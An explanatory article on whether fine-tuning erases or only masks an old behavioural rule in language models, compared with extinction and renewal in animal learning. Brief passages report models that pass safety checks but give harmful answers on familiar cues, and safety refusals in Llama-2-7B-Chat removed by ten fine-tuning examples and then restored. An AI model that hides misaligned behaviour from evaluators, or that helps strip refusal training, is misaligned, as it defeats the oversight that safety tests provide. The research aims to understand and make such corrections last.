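# Whether fine-tuning removes an old behavioural rule or only masks it

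## What it means for a new rule to mask an old one

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers use it to set how a model behaves, including how it addresses customers, which requests it refuses and which company policy it states. When the policy changes, a developer can fine-tune the model again on examples of the new one, and afterwards the model gives the new answer. The second round of training may have removed the old rule, or it may have masked it, so that the model follows it only in situations the new examples didn't cover. The two outcomes can look identical in ordinary use.

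### What fine-tuning changes

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey by over 100 independent experts, developers pre-train a model by running billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model with a broad store of information. Fine-tuning, in its plain form, then adjusts the same weights again.

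*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses "fine-tuning" to mean continued training at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that is often ten to a thousand times lower than the average in pre-training. Fine-tuning therefore makes small adjustments to a model that already has its old behaviour. This is one reason to suspect that the old behaviour survives, though small adjustments can add up to a large change over a long run.

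In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each prompt x with a written answer y that the model should give. Training then minimises −Σ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. This raises the probability of the supplied answers. If the examples contain only the new answer, the old one becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

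In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training aims to maximise the expected reward R(x, y) (*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, 2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards particular words one at a time, while reinforcement learning from human preferences judges whole responses and also shows which kinds to avoid. Training pushes directly against an old answer only if the model produces it during training, because only then does the answer receive a low score. For a related reason, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that lasting suppression needs practice at recovering from half-finished bad answers, which a model seldom produces once training has mostly corrected it.

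Researchers call training on a model's own outputs on-policy and training on outputs from another source off-policy. This distinction does not exactly match the one between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), for instance, compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's own answers and with supervised fine-tuning on a different model's answers.

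The choice of fine-tuning method affects how much of the earlier model survives. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and abilities significantly better than supervised fine-tuning that did about as well on the new task. This helps a developer who wants to add a skill, but it could be a drawback for one who wants to replace a rule, since a method that disturbs the rest of the model least might also leave more of the old rule in place. Their result does not show that this happens, because they tracked only abilities worth keeping.

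### Rule, ability and knowledge

A behavioural rule is what a model does in a given kind of situation, such as refusing a request or quoting a refund period. An ability is what it can do, such as counting letters or writing French. Stored knowledge is the information it holds, such as the fact that a shop once gave customers 30 days to return goods. A support assistant that quotes the current refund period, but can still tell a customer what the period was last year, has lost the old rule and kept the knowledge, as it should.

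The textbook on human feedback illustrates how models can share the same factual knowledge but behave differently. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues into fragments of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, also names Bush, but then adds his dates in office and stops.

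*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a model's capabilities and its propensities, the systematic tendencies in its behaviour. A behavioural rule is a propensity in this sense. The paper's hypothetical example is a system that can find the best allocation of staff to tasks but favours people of a certain gender or age. In this scheme, more capability never hurts performance, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

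Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to base language models, which may be unable to answer a test in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities they give to the alternative answers. In the same way, a model that has stopped giving an old answer may still be close to giving it.

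Most experiments on what fine-tuning leaves behind concern abilities or knowledge. Jain and colleagues worked mainly with models that count symbols in a string. *Retaining by Doing* measures forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks other than the one trained. Researchers judge whether a model has "unlearned" something with test sets such as RWKU, which tests for real-world facts, and WMDP, which tests for correct answers about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security.

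Extending this to behavioural rules requires an argument. A counting ability might survive because the new task still draws on it, but the model has no other use for a 30-day refund period. On the other hand, to swap one refund period for another, the model only has to change its preference between two answers it can already produce, and training might achieve that while leaving nearly everything else alone. He and colleagues studied something closer to a behavioural rule. They trained models to follow a planted hint to the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, then trained them to ignore it, and measured accuracy separately from hint-following.

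### Masking, erasure and gating

Erasure is the strictest of the three outcomes, and its definition needs a comparison model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, supply the pattern. Let D be the training data, F the part whose influence should go, and R what remains of D without F. Training involves chance, so each dataset gives a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning means that the altered model has the same distribution as a model trained on R from the start. Approximate unlearning allows a gap:

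Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here L(Θ′) is the distribution of the altered model, L(Θ_R) is the distribution of the model trained without F, and τ is the tolerance. The distance can be measured between weights or between outputs on a chosen range of prompts.

For a behavioural rule, F is the set of examples that taught the old rule. The comparison model is then a never-taught control, which had the same training, including the new rule, but never learned the old one. Erasure means that the fine-tuned model behaves like this control in every context and under further training. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of specified data, so they would not apply it to a change of policy. Their comparison model is still useful here because it defines how a model should behave if the old rule is gone.

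To judge whether corrective training has erased a rule, the model should be compared with a control that had the same corrective training but was never taught the rule. The control's rate may not be zero. Before He and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B to cheat, a planted hint already drew it to the wrong option on 26.1% of the questions that it got right without the hint. Training to cheat raised the figure to 70.3%, and supervised fine-tuning against cheating then lowered it to 5.9%, well below where it began. A control given only the fine-tuning against cheating might score anywhere between roughly zero and 26.1%, so neither of those figures can be assumed to indicate erasure.

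A new rule masks an old one when it governs the output in the contexts used for training, but whatever produces the old rule remains in the model and can govern the output elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a corresponding distinction between removal, which targets the influence of data on a model's weights, and suppression, which targets the model's outputs. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point to findings that many methods meant for removal may in practice work like suppression.

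Gating means that the model has learned to follow the old rule in some contexts and the new rule in others. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe models that pass ordinary safety questions but give harmful answers when the prompt resembles the data that taught the harmful behaviour. The old rule is not erased in either a gated or a masked model, and some cases will fit both descriptions. A masked model may return to the old rule on any prompt unfamiliar enough that the new training doesn't generalise to it, whereas a gated model returns to the old rule on particular cues and still gives the new answer to unfamiliar prompts without them.

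Only training in sequence tests whether a new rule has superseded an old one. If a developer mixes examples of both rules in one dataset, training pushes the model to learn when each applies. When the developer trains on the old rule first and the new rule second, the later data contain no examples of the old rule and no instruction to keep it for anything. Dubiński and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment.

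Three tests help show whether fine-tuning has removed an old rule or only masked it. The first is a context shift, in which researchers leave the weights unchanged and test the model with a prompt, format, language or kind of task that differs from the fine-tuning examples. The second examines the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode features of the input. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that activity to see whether a given piece of information can be read from it. The third is reverse fine-tuning, in which researchers retrain the model on the old behaviour and count the training steps needed to restore it.

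| | Old behaviour under a context shift | Information readable inside | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Returns, more often the less the context resembles the new training | Present | Faster than in the control |
| Erasure | No more common than in the control | No more than in the control | No faster than in the control |
| Gating | Returns where its cues appear, and stays away elsewhere | Present, together with whatever marks the cue | Faster than in the control |

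Jain and colleagues applied the two tests that go beyond outputs, probing and retraining, to small story-writing models. They pre-trained the models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Next, they probed the models for the twist and retrained them to write it. A control model that had seen no stories with twists in pre-training gave them a lower bound for the probe and a baseline for how quickly the models relearned.

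Probes have a weakness as tests for rules, because a probe that recovers "30 days" from the support assistant may have found knowledge the assistant should keep, or information that no longer affects any answer. Erasure as defined above concerns behaviour and further training, so a rule can count as erased even if such unused information remains. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, partly addressed this problem by measuring whether a model could use rules as well as whether it still represented them. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules from the fine-tuning data, and tracked three things as training continued: how often the model still wrote with the deleted rules, whether its internal activity still represented them as equivalent to the remaining rules, and whether it could still use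 them when they appeared in the preceding text.

The control matters even more for tests of relearning speed, because a capable model can learn a simple rule quickly from scratch. Telling a rule the model kept from one it relearned is a separate problem.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

Suppose a shop trains a support assistant to tell customers that they have 30 days to return a purchase. The shop later shortens the period to 14 days and trains the assistant to tell customers that instead. This example and all the numbers that follow are invented.

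Suppose the assistant gives the old answer with probability s(a − 6m), where s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives 50% at x = 0. Here a is the strength of the old rule, and m measures how closely the context matches the new training, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (the same kind of prompt). The 6 sets how strongly the new training works against the old answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also use the logistic function, to calculate a model's chance of success from its hidden level of ability relative to the difficulty of a task.

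Suppose one assistant learned the 30-day rule and then the 14-day rule on top of it, and has a = 2, while another never learned the 30-day rule and has a = −3.

| Context | Masked, a = 2 | Never taught, a = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| A chat question worded like the training examples (m = 1) | about 2% | about 0.01% |
| The same question in another language (m = 0.5) | 27% | about 0.25% |
| A returns page drafted as part of a longer job (m = 0.2) | 69% | 1.5% |

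Both assistants pass a test at m = 1. If the shop asks the masked assistant twenty questions in the familiar wording, there is about a 70% chance that it gives no old answers, and a single old answer would look like ordinary error. At m = 0.2, a handful of prompts would be enough to tell the two assistants apart.

More training of the same kind can still leave the old answer common where the context is least familiar. Raising the 6 to 10 lowers the masked assistant's rate of old answers from about 2% to 0.03% at m = 1, and from 27% to about 5% at m = 0.5, but the rate at m = 0.2 is still 50%.

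The formula cannot describe a gated assistant, because m combines every kind of resemblance into one number. Such an assistant might quote 14 days in any language and any format, but go back to 30 whenever a message has the layout of the shop's old order form. That could be correct if orders placed before the change keep the longer period, but it would be a fault if new orders still used the old layout.

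The formula also treats a as fixed, but researchers disagree partly about whether it stays fixed. Jain and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the old ability almost whole, and that the model learns a small, localised change, a "wrapper", that alters its output. Another view, based on the work of Luo and colleagues, is that fine-tuning stops the old behaviour early but wears away what produced it only much later, as training continues. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model keeps the old behaviour for some contexts and learns to use cues in the prompt to tell when to follow it.

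## The same question in animal learning

Psychologists have long disagreed about what happens to an animal's old behaviour when new experience contradicts it. Their standard case is extinction. An experimenter sounds a tone before each of several shocks until a rat freezes at the tone, then sounds the tone alone until the rat stops freezing. The rat may have lost its association between tone and shock, or it may have kept it and learned something else that holds back the response. Ivan Pavlov, who studied extinction in the 1920s, thought the association survived, because extinguished responses tended to return with time. *Rethinking Extinction*, a review by Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015), describes a version of his view as the predominant one, but argues that extinction may sometimes change the original memory too.

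### A model in which extinction is unlearning

The model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 implies the opposite. It represents the association between a signal and an outcome as a single number, V, which changes after every trial:

change in V = η(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the outcome (1 if the shock comes, 0 if it doesn't), ΣV is the total prediction from all the signals present, and η is the learning rate. The bigger the surprise, the more the animal learns. With the tone as the only signal and η = 0.5, the first shock raises V by 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Five trials with the shock and then five without it give these strengths:

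| Trial | V in training (shock) | V in extinction (no shock) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

By the end of extinction, the tone's V is almost back to its starting value. If the shocks resume, the next one raises V to 0.52, compared with 0.50 for a tone the rat has never heard. The model therefore predicts that an extinguished response will not return in a new room or after a long wait, and that relearning will take about as long as the original learning.

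### How extinguished responses return

Experiments contradict all of these predictions. In renewal, the response returns when the animal meets the signal outside the context where extinction took place. A context is the set of background features that stay constant during a session. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes one experiment in which the contexts differed in their floor bars, walls, smell, and arrangement of levers and food cups.

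Researchers name renewal designs by the contexts of training, extinction and test, in that order. In an ABA design the animal returns to the training context for the test, and in ABC it goes to a third context. In AAB, training and extinction happen in the same context and the test happens in a new one. In a classic 1979 experiment, Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles trained rats to respond to a signal in context A, extinguished the response in B, and then tested the rats in A, B or C. They measured the response by how much the signal suppressed the rats' other behaviour. The response returned in A and C but not in B. *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) later used this experiment to test a model.

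An ABA test both takes the animal out of the extinction context and returns it to the context where it learned the response. Renewal in C, a new context, shows that leaving the extinction context can be enough to bring the response back. AAB designs also test this, but their results are less consistent. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, twelve rats that had learned and then lost a response in one context responded even less when tested in another. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* reports an average of 4.3 avoidance responses outside the extinction context and 3.2 inside it, and the size of this effect did not differ reliably between the three designs.

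Renewal can also restore the particular form of the old behaviour. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats were given a row of levers and rewarded only for pressing the middle one. They learned to press mostly that lever and its neighbours, but their presses became more scattered during extinction. The old pattern briefly reappeared when they were returned to the training context.

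The response can return without a change of room. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after a delay, and Gershman and colleagues note that 48 hours can be enough. In reinstatement, the experimenter gives the animal shocks without the tone. The tone then produces fear again, provided the animal received those shocks in the same context as the later test. In rapid reacquisition, the animal relearns the association faster than it first learned it.

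Dunsmoor and colleagues add that a response that recovers spontaneously is usually weaker than it was originally, and soon disappears again if the signal keeps appearing without the outcome. This might mean that extinction erased part of the association, or only that the competing learning was strong.

The Rescorla-Wagner equation can produce some renewal if the room also counts as a signal. Suppose the tone has a strength of 1 and the extinction room starts at 0. Each trial without a shock lowers both by the same amount, and learning stops when they add up to zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. In another room with no strength of its own, the total prediction rises to 0.5, because half of the correction went to the extinction room instead of the tone. Experimenters have observed such "protection from extinction" when they present another stimulus along with the signal. This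 can't explain spontaneous recovery, though, because the room stays the same.

### Two associations and a context that selects between them

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, argues that extinction leaves the first association in place and adds a second, "tone, no shock". Bouton compares the signal to an ambiguous word, whose meaning depends on context. The animal retrieves the second association in the extinction context and tends to fall back on the first elsewhere. Bouton also treats time as a context, so spontaneous recovery counts as renewal after a change of time.

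This account is incomplete without a reason why the second association depends on context more than the first. Order of learning can't be the whole reason, because it has an exception that Bouton's later review, *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* (2004), acknowledges. An animal that hears a tone many times with no consequence is later slower to learn that the tone predicts a shock, and this effect depends on context even though the animal learned it first. Bouton tentatively suggests that a tone paired with nothing important becomes partly a feature of the place.

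Brain recordings support the view that the first association survives. Dunsmoor and colleagues describe neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region involved in learning fear, that kept responding to the signal after the fear response had declined. But in human tasks without a fear component, typically only 45–65% of participants show renewal, according to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*.

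Gershman and colleagues gave the idea of competing associations a mathematical form. In their model, the animal assumes that a hidden "latent cause" produces everything it observes on a trial, including the signal, the outcome and the context. It groups similar trials under one cause and expects a shock to the extent that the cause now at work has produced shocks before. After t trials, the probability that the next one comes from a given cause, before the animal observes it, is

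existing cause k: N_k/(t + α)
new cause: α/(t + α)

where N_k is the number of trials already assigned to cause k, and α sets how readily the animal infers new causes. The animal then combines this with how well each cause explains the trial.

In their simulation, a change of room makes a new cause much more probable. With α = 0.1 and 20 training trials, the probability of a new cause before the first extinction trial is 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. If the tone then sounds without a shock in the training room, the model's equations raise this probability to about 1%, because one missing shock is only a small departure from the pattern. If the room is also new, the probability rises to about 18%, and it grows as similar trials accumulate. After 50 extinction trials in the second room, the model had assigned most training and extinction trials to different causes. It reproduced renewal in contexts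 A and C, and no renewal in B.

Gershman and colleagues also used the model to explain an exception in very young rats. Rats that learned and lost a response at 16 or 17 days old showed no ABA renewal, but rats that learned it at 16 days and lost it at 22 days did. Setting α to zero for the younger ages reproduces this pattern, because the model then cannot infer a new cause and extinction has to alter the old one. Gershman and colleagues chose that setting to fit the data, so the match shows that the explanation is possible but is not independent evidence for it. The model also does not represent elapsed time, so it does not explain spontaneous recovery.

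### When extinction weakens the old association

The latent-cause account allows for unlearning. If the animal attributes an extinction trial to the old cause, it revises what it expects from it. A sudden and complete absence of shocks makes the animal more likely to infer a new cause, which leaves the old association intact. Gershman and other colleagues tested this in 2013 with "gradual extinction", in which shocks still followed some of the signals but became rarer. Rats that received five shocks on this schedule later showed less spontaneous recovery and reinstatement than rats that received none.

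In another procedure, experimenters present the signal once as a reminder and start extinction ten minutes later, while the memory may be open to change. Monfils and colleagues found in 2009 that this prevented renewal, spontaneous recovery, reinstatement and rapid reacquisition in rats. Some other laboratories failed to find the effect in rodents and in people. A large number of extinction trials (800) also reduced renewal in rats. This result is hard to reconcile with Bouton's account, in which even a very strong second association should remain tied to its context.

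Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) report the strongest evidence of erasure in the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They trained mice on two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time. Some mice then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking in anticipation. For others, these unrewarded A trials were randomly mixed with B trials that still brought sugar. After further sessions in which neither tone brought sugar, both tones again brought it half the time. Mice that had heard only A in the second stage relearned its link to sugar within a few trials. Mice that had still received sugar after B relearned A's link about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it.

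Jeong and colleagues explain this by what they think the mice store, which is how often the tone came before a reward:

P(tone → reward) = P(tone ← reward) × P(reward)/P(tone)

The left side is the chance that a reward follows the tone, and P(tone ← reward) is the share of rewards that the tone preceded. Standard extinction reduces P(reward) to zero, and the response disappears. The stored share survives extinction because it changes only when a reward arrives. Rewards that arrive without tone A reduce this share. In a further group, rewarded B trials began only after five daily sessions of A alone, and these mice also relearned A more slowly than B. Latent-cause models predict fast relearning in this group, because the early sessions should already have set the old association apart.

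Erasure would produce relearning at the original speed, but some mice never relearned, which suggests that something of the earlier training remained. Jeong and colleagues think these mice may have become hesitant to act on an association they had once unlearned. More generally, Dunsmoor and colleagues warn that the absence of a returning response is necessary but not sufficient evidence of erasure, because strong competing learning could also keep the response from returning. In both gradual extinction and the experiment with two tones, the old outcome still occurred during the later phase, so neither is a clean case of an old rule followed only by its replacement.

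A more direct way to try to prevent renewal is to carry out extinction in several contexts, which is the animal counterpart of training a new rule on varied prompts. Dunsmoor and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced renewal more than extinction in a single context did. The Rescorla-Wagner calculation suggests one reason. Each new room shields half of the tone's remaining strength and the other half is lost, so over three rooms the strength falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. Another possible reason, from latent-cause models, is that variety makes the extinction cause fit more of the places where the animal might later meet the signal. But Jeong and colleagues describe the results of modified extinction procedures in general as variable across studies. A return to the training context is also an especially hard test, because that context may itself predict the old outcome.

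### What carries over to neural networks

The closest parallel between animal learning and neural network training is the arithmetic. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a single linear unit with squared error, this gives the Rescorla-Wagner equation. The example of the tone and the room therefore shows that error correction can fix an output and still leave part of the old association in the weights, if some of the correction goes to another input's weight. The example doesn't show how often this happens in a network with billions of weights.

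Network training also differs from animal learning in ways that could favour erasure. In *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) write that animals often switch behaviour suddenly after a few trials and suppress the old response, while networks learn gradually over many repetitions and tend to lose earlier solutions when trained on new tasks. Animals may also have a reason to keep old fears, since ignoring a real danger is worse for them than freezing at a harmless tone.

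Counterconditioning, in which a tone that once predicted a shock comes to predict food, is a closer parallel to a change of policy than extinction is. In extinction the experimenter only withholds an outcome, whereas a developer supplies a new answer. Bouton applies his account to counterconditioning as well. Renewal also occurs after punishment, according to *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*. This finding is relevant to reinforcement learning that gives the old answer a low score.

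The animal experiments are not evidence about language models, but their designs suggest tests. For the invented refund assistant, these could be:

| Animal design | Test of the assistant |
|---|---|
| ABA renewal | Teach the two rules in different formats, then ask in the format of the old one |
| ABC renewal | Do the same, but ask in a format that neither round of training used |
| AAB renewal | Teach both rules in one format, then ask in another |
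| Reinstatement | Train briefly on text that mentions 30-day returns but contains no customer question, then ask |
| Rapid reacquisition | Retrain on the 30-day answer and compare the speed with a never-taught control |

An ABA test alone can't distinguish masking from gating, because the old answer should return with the old format in either case. A developer would also need the ABC test. Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in models, because a model's weights don't change while it is unused, although a later date in the prompt would change the context.

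## The view that the old rule stays intact under a small change

The wrapper account began with Jain and colleagues, who considered three things fine-tuning could do to an ability the developer no longer wants. It could delete the ability, strengthen another ability that takes over, or leave the old one working and change only its output. To find out which happens, they built small models with abilities they had chosen, fine-tuned them, and then examined their internals.

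### What it means to have an ability

Their definition of an ability doesn't depend on the model's final answer. It splits each input x into x_i, which identifies the task, and x_d, the data to work on. In a request to count the a's in a string, x_i is the request and x_d is the string. Let f be the function that gives the correct answer. A model with L layers has the ability if, for every input with that request, there is some layer l ≤ L where

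Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

Here Read_l(M(x)) is the output of a linear probe trained on the model's activity at layer l. A model that always gives the wrong count therefore still has the ability if a probe can recover the right count from an intermediate layer. This is a weak requirement for survival, since the model need not be able to use the count.

Fine-tuning can then teach the model a further function g, so that its answer becomes g(f(x_d)). When a few identifiable components implement g, Jain and colleagues call it a wrapper. In the invented refund assistant, a wrapper would change an internal "30 days" to "14 days" before the assistant answers. An old ability is strongly relevant to a new task if some g can turn its output into the right answer on every input the new task covers, and weakly relevant if g works only on the fine-tuning examples.

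### From counting a's to counting b's

The main experiment used models of about 3 million parameters, trained to count letters in strings of a's, b's and c's and to do four related tasks. Each prompt began with markers that named the task and the letter. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, they added b's so that each string had exactly one more b than a. A model could then get every answer right by adding one to its old count of a's, g(n) = n + 1. On a string with 14 a's and 9 b's, this shortcut gives 15 instead of 9.

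When every fine-tuning string had this link, the models took the shortcut. These are their accuracies after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the highest rate in pre-training:

| Pre-training requests for a / b / c | Counting b's, link present | Counting b's, no link | Counting a's, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% / 0.1% / 0% | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 90% / 10% / 0% | 100% | 3.6% | 13.5% |
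| 50% / 30% / 20% | 100% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the models in the last two rows counted b's with 99.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning them on this same task left them mostly unable to do it on ordinary strings. But when a fifth of the fine-tuning strings broke the link, the same kinds of model still counted b's with more than 99% accuracy.

### Four tests of what remained

The models in the table seemed, from their answers, to have lost much of their ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues used four tests to find out whether the ability was really gone.

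One method was pruning, which means removing parts of the network. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w × ∂Loss/∂w. They calculated this change for the old task and removed the neurons whose removal should reduce the loss most. In models that had seen few b's in pre-training and were fine-tuned at the lower learning rate of 10⁻⁶, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, while accuracy on b's fell. They chose the neurons using examples of the old task, so pruning is partly a search for the old ability. Still, removing so few neurons is very unlikely to create a counting mechanism that wasn't already there.

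They also trained linear probes on each layer. The probes could still recover the count of a's, in much the same pattern across layers as before fine-tuning. The probes did worse only when the learning rate was higher and the model had seen few b's in pre-training. However, they didn't test probes on a model that had never learned to count a's, so the results don't show how much of the count a probe could recover from such a model.

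For the third test, Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Because they had specified the mechanism, they could look directly at the model's attention, which controls how much each position in the text draws on the others. The original model attended to the a's, and it still attended to them after being fine-tuned at a low learning rate to count b's.

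Part of that result arose because, without the link between the letters, the model trained at the low learning rate barely learned the new task, counting b's correctly only 27% of the time. The linked data give better evidence, because the model trained on them scored 94% on linked strings while still attending to the a's. With a learning rate ten times higher and no link, the model reached 99% and attended to the b's, though some attention to the a's remained.

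The fourth test was reverse fine-tuning. Models that were good at counting b's before fine-tuning relearned to count a's in roughly 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had seen few b's took about 3,000. As a baseline, Jain and colleagues trained a model from scratch to count b's and then fine-tuned it to count a's. It needed 4,500 steps and learned to do so only at the higher learning rate.

The fastest recoveries should be interpreted with care because, in the models with the 90/10 split, fine-tuning without the link had left accuracy on a's at 85% or more at every learning rate, so there was little to restore. With the link always present, accuracy on a's had fallen to between 14% and 52%, and these models also recovered quickly. The slowest recoveries came from the models in which pruning had given the clearest evidence of a wrapper. They took 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the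 baseline's 4,500, a much smaller advantage than one would expect if the old ability were intact and only a dozen neurons were blocking it.

### The same request with a different answer

In these experiments the old and new tasks had different prompts, so a model could count a's when asked for a's and b's when asked for b's without conflict. A new refund policy, by contrast, changes the answer to the same question. Two further experiments by Jain and colleagues are closer to that case.

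In one experiment, researchers trained models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Retraining then restored the correct answer about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning. It also took less time than teaching the task to models that had never learned to count a's, even though those models had not been trained on wrong answers, which should have given them an advantage. Probes could also still read the number of a's. This is the best evidence among the counting results that an old response can survive direct training against it.

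In the other experiment, Jain and colleagues tested a context shift by giving the counting task three interchangeable markers. During pre-training, one marker appeared with requests for all three letters, and the other two appeared only with requests for a's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using only the first marker. The model could no longer count a's with that marker. It still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b's had been common enough in pre-training.

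This resembles ABA renewal, because the old response returned in a context where the model had learned it. It is also ambiguous in the same way, because two of the markers had only appeared with a's, so the model might have learned to count a's whenever those markers appeared, which would be gating. Jain and colleagues did not report a test with a new marker, which would correspond to an ABC design.

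### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and retraining tests on their story-writing models, which had 91 million parameters. The models were trained on TinyStories-Instruct, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that may list features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist.

They tried three ways of fine-tuning the models to stop writing twists. "Filtering" removed every story with a twist from the data. "Mix and match" did the same and replaced the word "foreshadowing" with "twist" in the instructions. "Randomisation" filtered the data and then added requests for a twist to stories that had none, which trained the model to ignore the request.

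Next, they retrained all these models on stories with twists, along with the never-taught control. A version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to recognise twists with 92% accuracy, judged the stories. This is how often the models wrote a twist when asked for one:

| Earlier training (fine-tuning rate) | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (higher) | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
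| Randomisation (higher) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match (higher) | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering (lower) | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomisation (lower) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match (lower) | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, no twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The comparison is fairest for randomisation, because those models and the control all started at 12%. After 30 steps, the model fine-tuned at the higher rate had reached 56% and the control 31%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up, at 81%.

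The individual percentages are noisy. All but one are rounded multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, 56% and 31% mean nine stories and five stories out of 16. Even if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The loss on stories with twists is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on classifying a handful of stories. In the fine-tuned models, this loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes also recognised twists much better in the fine-tuned models than in the control. At the lower learning rate, the probes did almost as well as in the model before fine-tuning. The pattern was similar but weaker at the higher rate.

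After filtering, the models started out writing twists 44% or 69% of the time, compared with 12% after randomisation. This matters for a developer who wants to change a rule, because showing the model the old request with a different response did much more to stop the old behaviour than leaving that behaviour out of the new data. Randomisation brought the models' output down to the control's level, but they were still quicker to relearn the behaviour.

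### Facts that come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, reached a similar view by studying forgetting. They describe task performance as a combination of knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task. In spurious forgetting, new training disrupts the alignment but the knowledge survives.

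Researchers invented biographies for 200,000 people and pre-trained a model on statements about half of them, such as their birthdays and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

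To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. This restored accuracy to 96%, even at the end of training on the new people. The retraining could not have taught the model the missing answers, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. Few relearning experiments rule out new learning so clearly. Researchers can't hold out answers in this way for a single rule such as a refund period, because any retraining example that restores the 30-day answer also teaches it.

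Their analysis of the weights suggests how the facts could survive. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question training, apparently undoing it. Later changes to the lower layers were nearly at right angles to it. Suppose a layer turns input X into output Y = WX, and training changes W by an amount ΔW for which WᵀΔW = 0. Then

Yᵀ(ΔY) = XᵀWᵀΔW X = 0

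The change in the output is at right angles to the old output, so it adds to the old signal without removing it. Zheng and colleagues proved results of this kind for a simplified network of linear layers, but they think only the lower layers of a real model are likely to meet the condition.

They also found a case closer to a behavioural rule. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, initially refused all those in a standard test, for a safety score of 100%. Fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity reduced the score to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought it back to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to rebuild everything the original safety training had taught, but without a control model that was never taught to refuse, it is hard to know how much refusing a capable model could learn from them.

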